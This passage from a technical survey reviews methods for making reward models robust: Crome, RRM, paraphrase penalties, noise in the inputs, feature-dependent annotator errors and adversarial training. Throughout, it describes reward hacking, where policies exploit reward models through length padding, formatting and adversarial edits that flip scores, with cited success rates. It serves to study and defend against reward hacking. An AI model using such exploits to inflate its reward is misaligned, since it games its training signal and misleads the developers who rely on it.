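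Some of the gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge. When a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the edits, Crome's lead over RRM in models that compare responses directly fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Ties did help here, though, as every kind that Srivastava and colleagues tried gave higher accuracy than the edits alone.

They ran best-of-n with up to 32 responses but didn't train a policy. With 4 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 28.0% of prompts and RRM's on 14.1%. With 32, it preferred Crome's on 45.5% and RRM's on 22.0%. The lead grew only because ties became rarer. At every n, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, so its advantage didn't increase with optimization pressure.

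Their safety test gives a clearer view of exploitation. It measures how often the selected response went along with a harmful request:

| Number of responses | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Stronger selection made the answers less safe with all three reward models. Crome slowed the decline in safety, and RRM hardly affected it.

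### Paraphrases that should score the same

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, built the benchmark of altered texts from 28 kinds of change, including typos, paraphrases and extra punctuation. To make a reward model less sensitive to such changes, they had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every response in the training data. They then trained the model on human ratings of single responses, with the loss

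(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the rating, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α is 10. The second term has the same shape as the tie loss on a small gap, so each paraphrase works like a tie between two responses that differ only in wording.

The penalty made the reward model more consistent but less accurate on the original texts:

| Category | Original texts, ordinary | Original texts, penalized | Altered texts, ordinary | Altered texts, penalized |
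|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, with the original ratings, also reduced the drop between original and altered texts, but by less.

Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned a policy on the chosen ones. The penalized model led to better answers in both cases, and these won up to 59% of comparisons with answers from the ordinary model. Llama 3 70B judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so it may have favored a model trained on its own wording.

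Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a smaller benefit from paraphrase training. They searched for small edits that would make a reward model score a rejected response above the preferred one. After paraphrase training, the searches needed about 25–30% more edits but still succeeded in more than 92% of cases, almost as often as before. The two results are compatible because the changes in reWordBench are the same for every model, whereas a search uses the model's own scores to find its weak points, as a policy does.

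### Noise in the inputs

A developer can also leave the labels unchanged and add noise to the responses. In the two-feature example, suppose each pair's differences in quality and length have a variance of 1, and the developer adds independent noise of variance v to both. For small gaps, this works like a penalty on the squared weights and divides each weight by 1 + v. At v = 1, the weights fall from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.1, as they do when 25% of the labels are flipped. Evenly spread input noise therefore has the same weakness as evenly spread label noise, whereas adding the noise to length alone would give weights of 0.4 and 0.1.

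Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, tested input noise on reward models trained from only 1,000 preference pairs. A frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a small network learned to score the embeddings. Adding noisy copies made the dataset up to eight times as large. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward for best-of-16:

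| Added data (eight times the original size) | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Noise added directly to the embeddings | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| Noise added to a learned code (LENS) | 2.20 | 1.48 |

LENS, the paper's method, compresses each response's embedding into a code of about 16 numbers, adds noise to the code, and expands it back into an embedding. The noise therefore moves the embedding mainly in directions in which real responses vary. Adding noise directly to the embeddings made almost no difference on average, and with four times the data it lowered the gold reward on HH-RLHF to 1.32.

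Besides adding noise, LENS trains its compression step to keep preferred and rejected responses apart, and it combines the responses into new pairs. With four times the data, gold reward was 1.63 when the noise had a variance of 0.001, 1.96 at 0.01 and 1.51 at 1. Even at the lowest variance, gold reward was 0.20 higher than with the original data, so much of the benefit may come from the other steps. Best-of-16 sampling is also a mild test of exploitability, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original policy.

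Tamber and colleagues tried worst-case noise in place of random noise. They moved the embeddings a small step in the direction that most increased the loss, and trained on both the clean and the shifted versions. This alone made the reward model somewhat harder to exploit with edits. They then combined it with three kinds of altered text, penalizing the reward model whenever an altered response scored above its original.

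An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against the combined reward model won 46.3% of comparisons with one trained against an ordinary reward model, and lost 42.6%. With twice the KL penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. It also tended to stay closer to its starting point, even though Tamber and colleagues had put the rewards on a common scale before training. The improvement is modest but statistically significant. We can't tell from this experiment how much of it came from the embedding noise.

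### When annotators' errors depend on the features

Annotators' own errors can also depend on a feature, and the reward model then learns a bias. Suppose quality alone should decide every comparison, and the responses in each pair differ by one unit of quality and one unit of length. Annotators mislabel 10% of the pairs in which the better response is longer and 40% of those in which it is shorter. If the two kinds of pairs are equally common, the average error rate is 25%.

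The better response wins 90% of the comparisons where it is longer and 60% of those where it is shorter. The reward model's weights must therefore satisfy

w_quality + w_length = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

w_quality − w_length = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

The solution depends on how the errors are spread:

| Errors | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on every pair | 1.10 | 0 |
| 10% if the better response is longer, 40% if it is shorter | 1.30 | 0.90 |

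Both datasets contain the same number of wrong labels, and the better response still wins most of the time in every kind of pair. But when the errors are uneven, a policy gains more reward from two units of padding than from one unit of quality.

More data doesn't help, because the annotators' own choices produce the win rates of 90% and 60%. With 200 pairs, the estimated weight on length is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.20. With 20,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the estimate stays around 0.90 when it should be zero. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proves a related result for ratings of single responses, showing that training fits the errors most strongly on the inputs where they are most common.

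Random flips barely change the bias either. Flipping a further 10% of the labels lowers the weights on quality and length to 0.92 and 0.60, so length's weight falls only from 69% to 65% of quality's. Adding enough ties on pairs that differ only in length would bring the weights to 1.10 and 0, the same as if the annotators' errors had been spread evenly.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared different patterns of error on simulated walking robots. A program labelled pairs of recorded movements by their true reward, and the researchers reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels according to various rules. They trained the robots with RIME, a method that tries to find and correct wrong labels. The table gives the average true reward when 30% of labels were wrong:

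| Labels reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| According to differences in joint force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| On similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Where the reward model was least sure | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On similar movements where it was also unsure | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Targeted errors did more damage than random ones on two of the robots but less on Walker. Each figure averages five runs, with standard deviations of roughly 70 to 230, so many of the differences could be due to chance. RIME was designed for random errors, and in 94% of the HalfCheetah comparisons with three methods that don't try to remove noise, it did not come out best.

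Reversing labels where the reward model was uncertain did a lot of harm on HalfCheetah, even though errors on close pairs are usually mild. Ordinary errors on close pairs still leave the better option preferred in at least half the labels, but this rule reverses every label in the uncertain group, which trains the model on the wrong order. The group also changes as the model learns, and pairs with similar predicted rewards may not be close in true reward.

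Errors by an AI annotator sometimes did much less harm than random errors. A 7-billion-parameter model that compared images of a pole balancing on a cart was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on images that looked nearly the same. The policy trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with the same rate of random errors. But the policy trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, which had a 7.0% error rate, scored −158, worse than the −22 reached with random errors. The results for the larger model come from a single run.

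### What if nobody knows the spurious feature?

Ties on one feature don't change the reward model's weights on the others. If the reward model in the two-feature example also gives bold type a weight of 0.1, a policy can still gain 3 points by adding 30 units of bold type. Liu and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN, a method that separates length from quality but corrects for nothing else. ODIN's policy wrote the shortest answers, at 1,559 characters, but its length-adjusted win rate was 48.3%, compared with 52.5% for RRM's. On MT-Bench, however, ODIN scored slightly higher.

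Listing every spurious feature in advance is probably impossible. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative responses, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and found severe failures on some of them. Its analysis suggests that isolated surface cues, such as length or a stock phrase, describe reward hacking poorly.

Software can find some candidate features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a preference benchmark for features that predict the label and rediscovered length and formatting, although neither was specified in advance. Its strongest finding in the safety questions was apologetic refusals. But refusing a harmful request is often right, so someone still has to decide which features are spurious. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can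 separate the wanted factors from the spurious ones without measuring the spurious ones.

RRM and Crome don't require a list of spurious features, because borrowed answers differ in all the ways that answers in the dataset do. But both methods label a fluent answer and a garbled one a tie when the question is unrelated to both answers, which pushes the model to give fluency less weight. Borrowed answers also can't cover a trick that never appears in the data. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well Crome works on new kinds of spurious feature.

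*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) deals with this by training a policy to look for poor responses that the reward model overrates, then adding them to the training data. The resulting reward models were harder to hack and produced better policies, but such training covers only the weaknesses that the search finds. Even after Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model against several kinds of alteration at once, long searches for misleading edits succeeded in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of edit.
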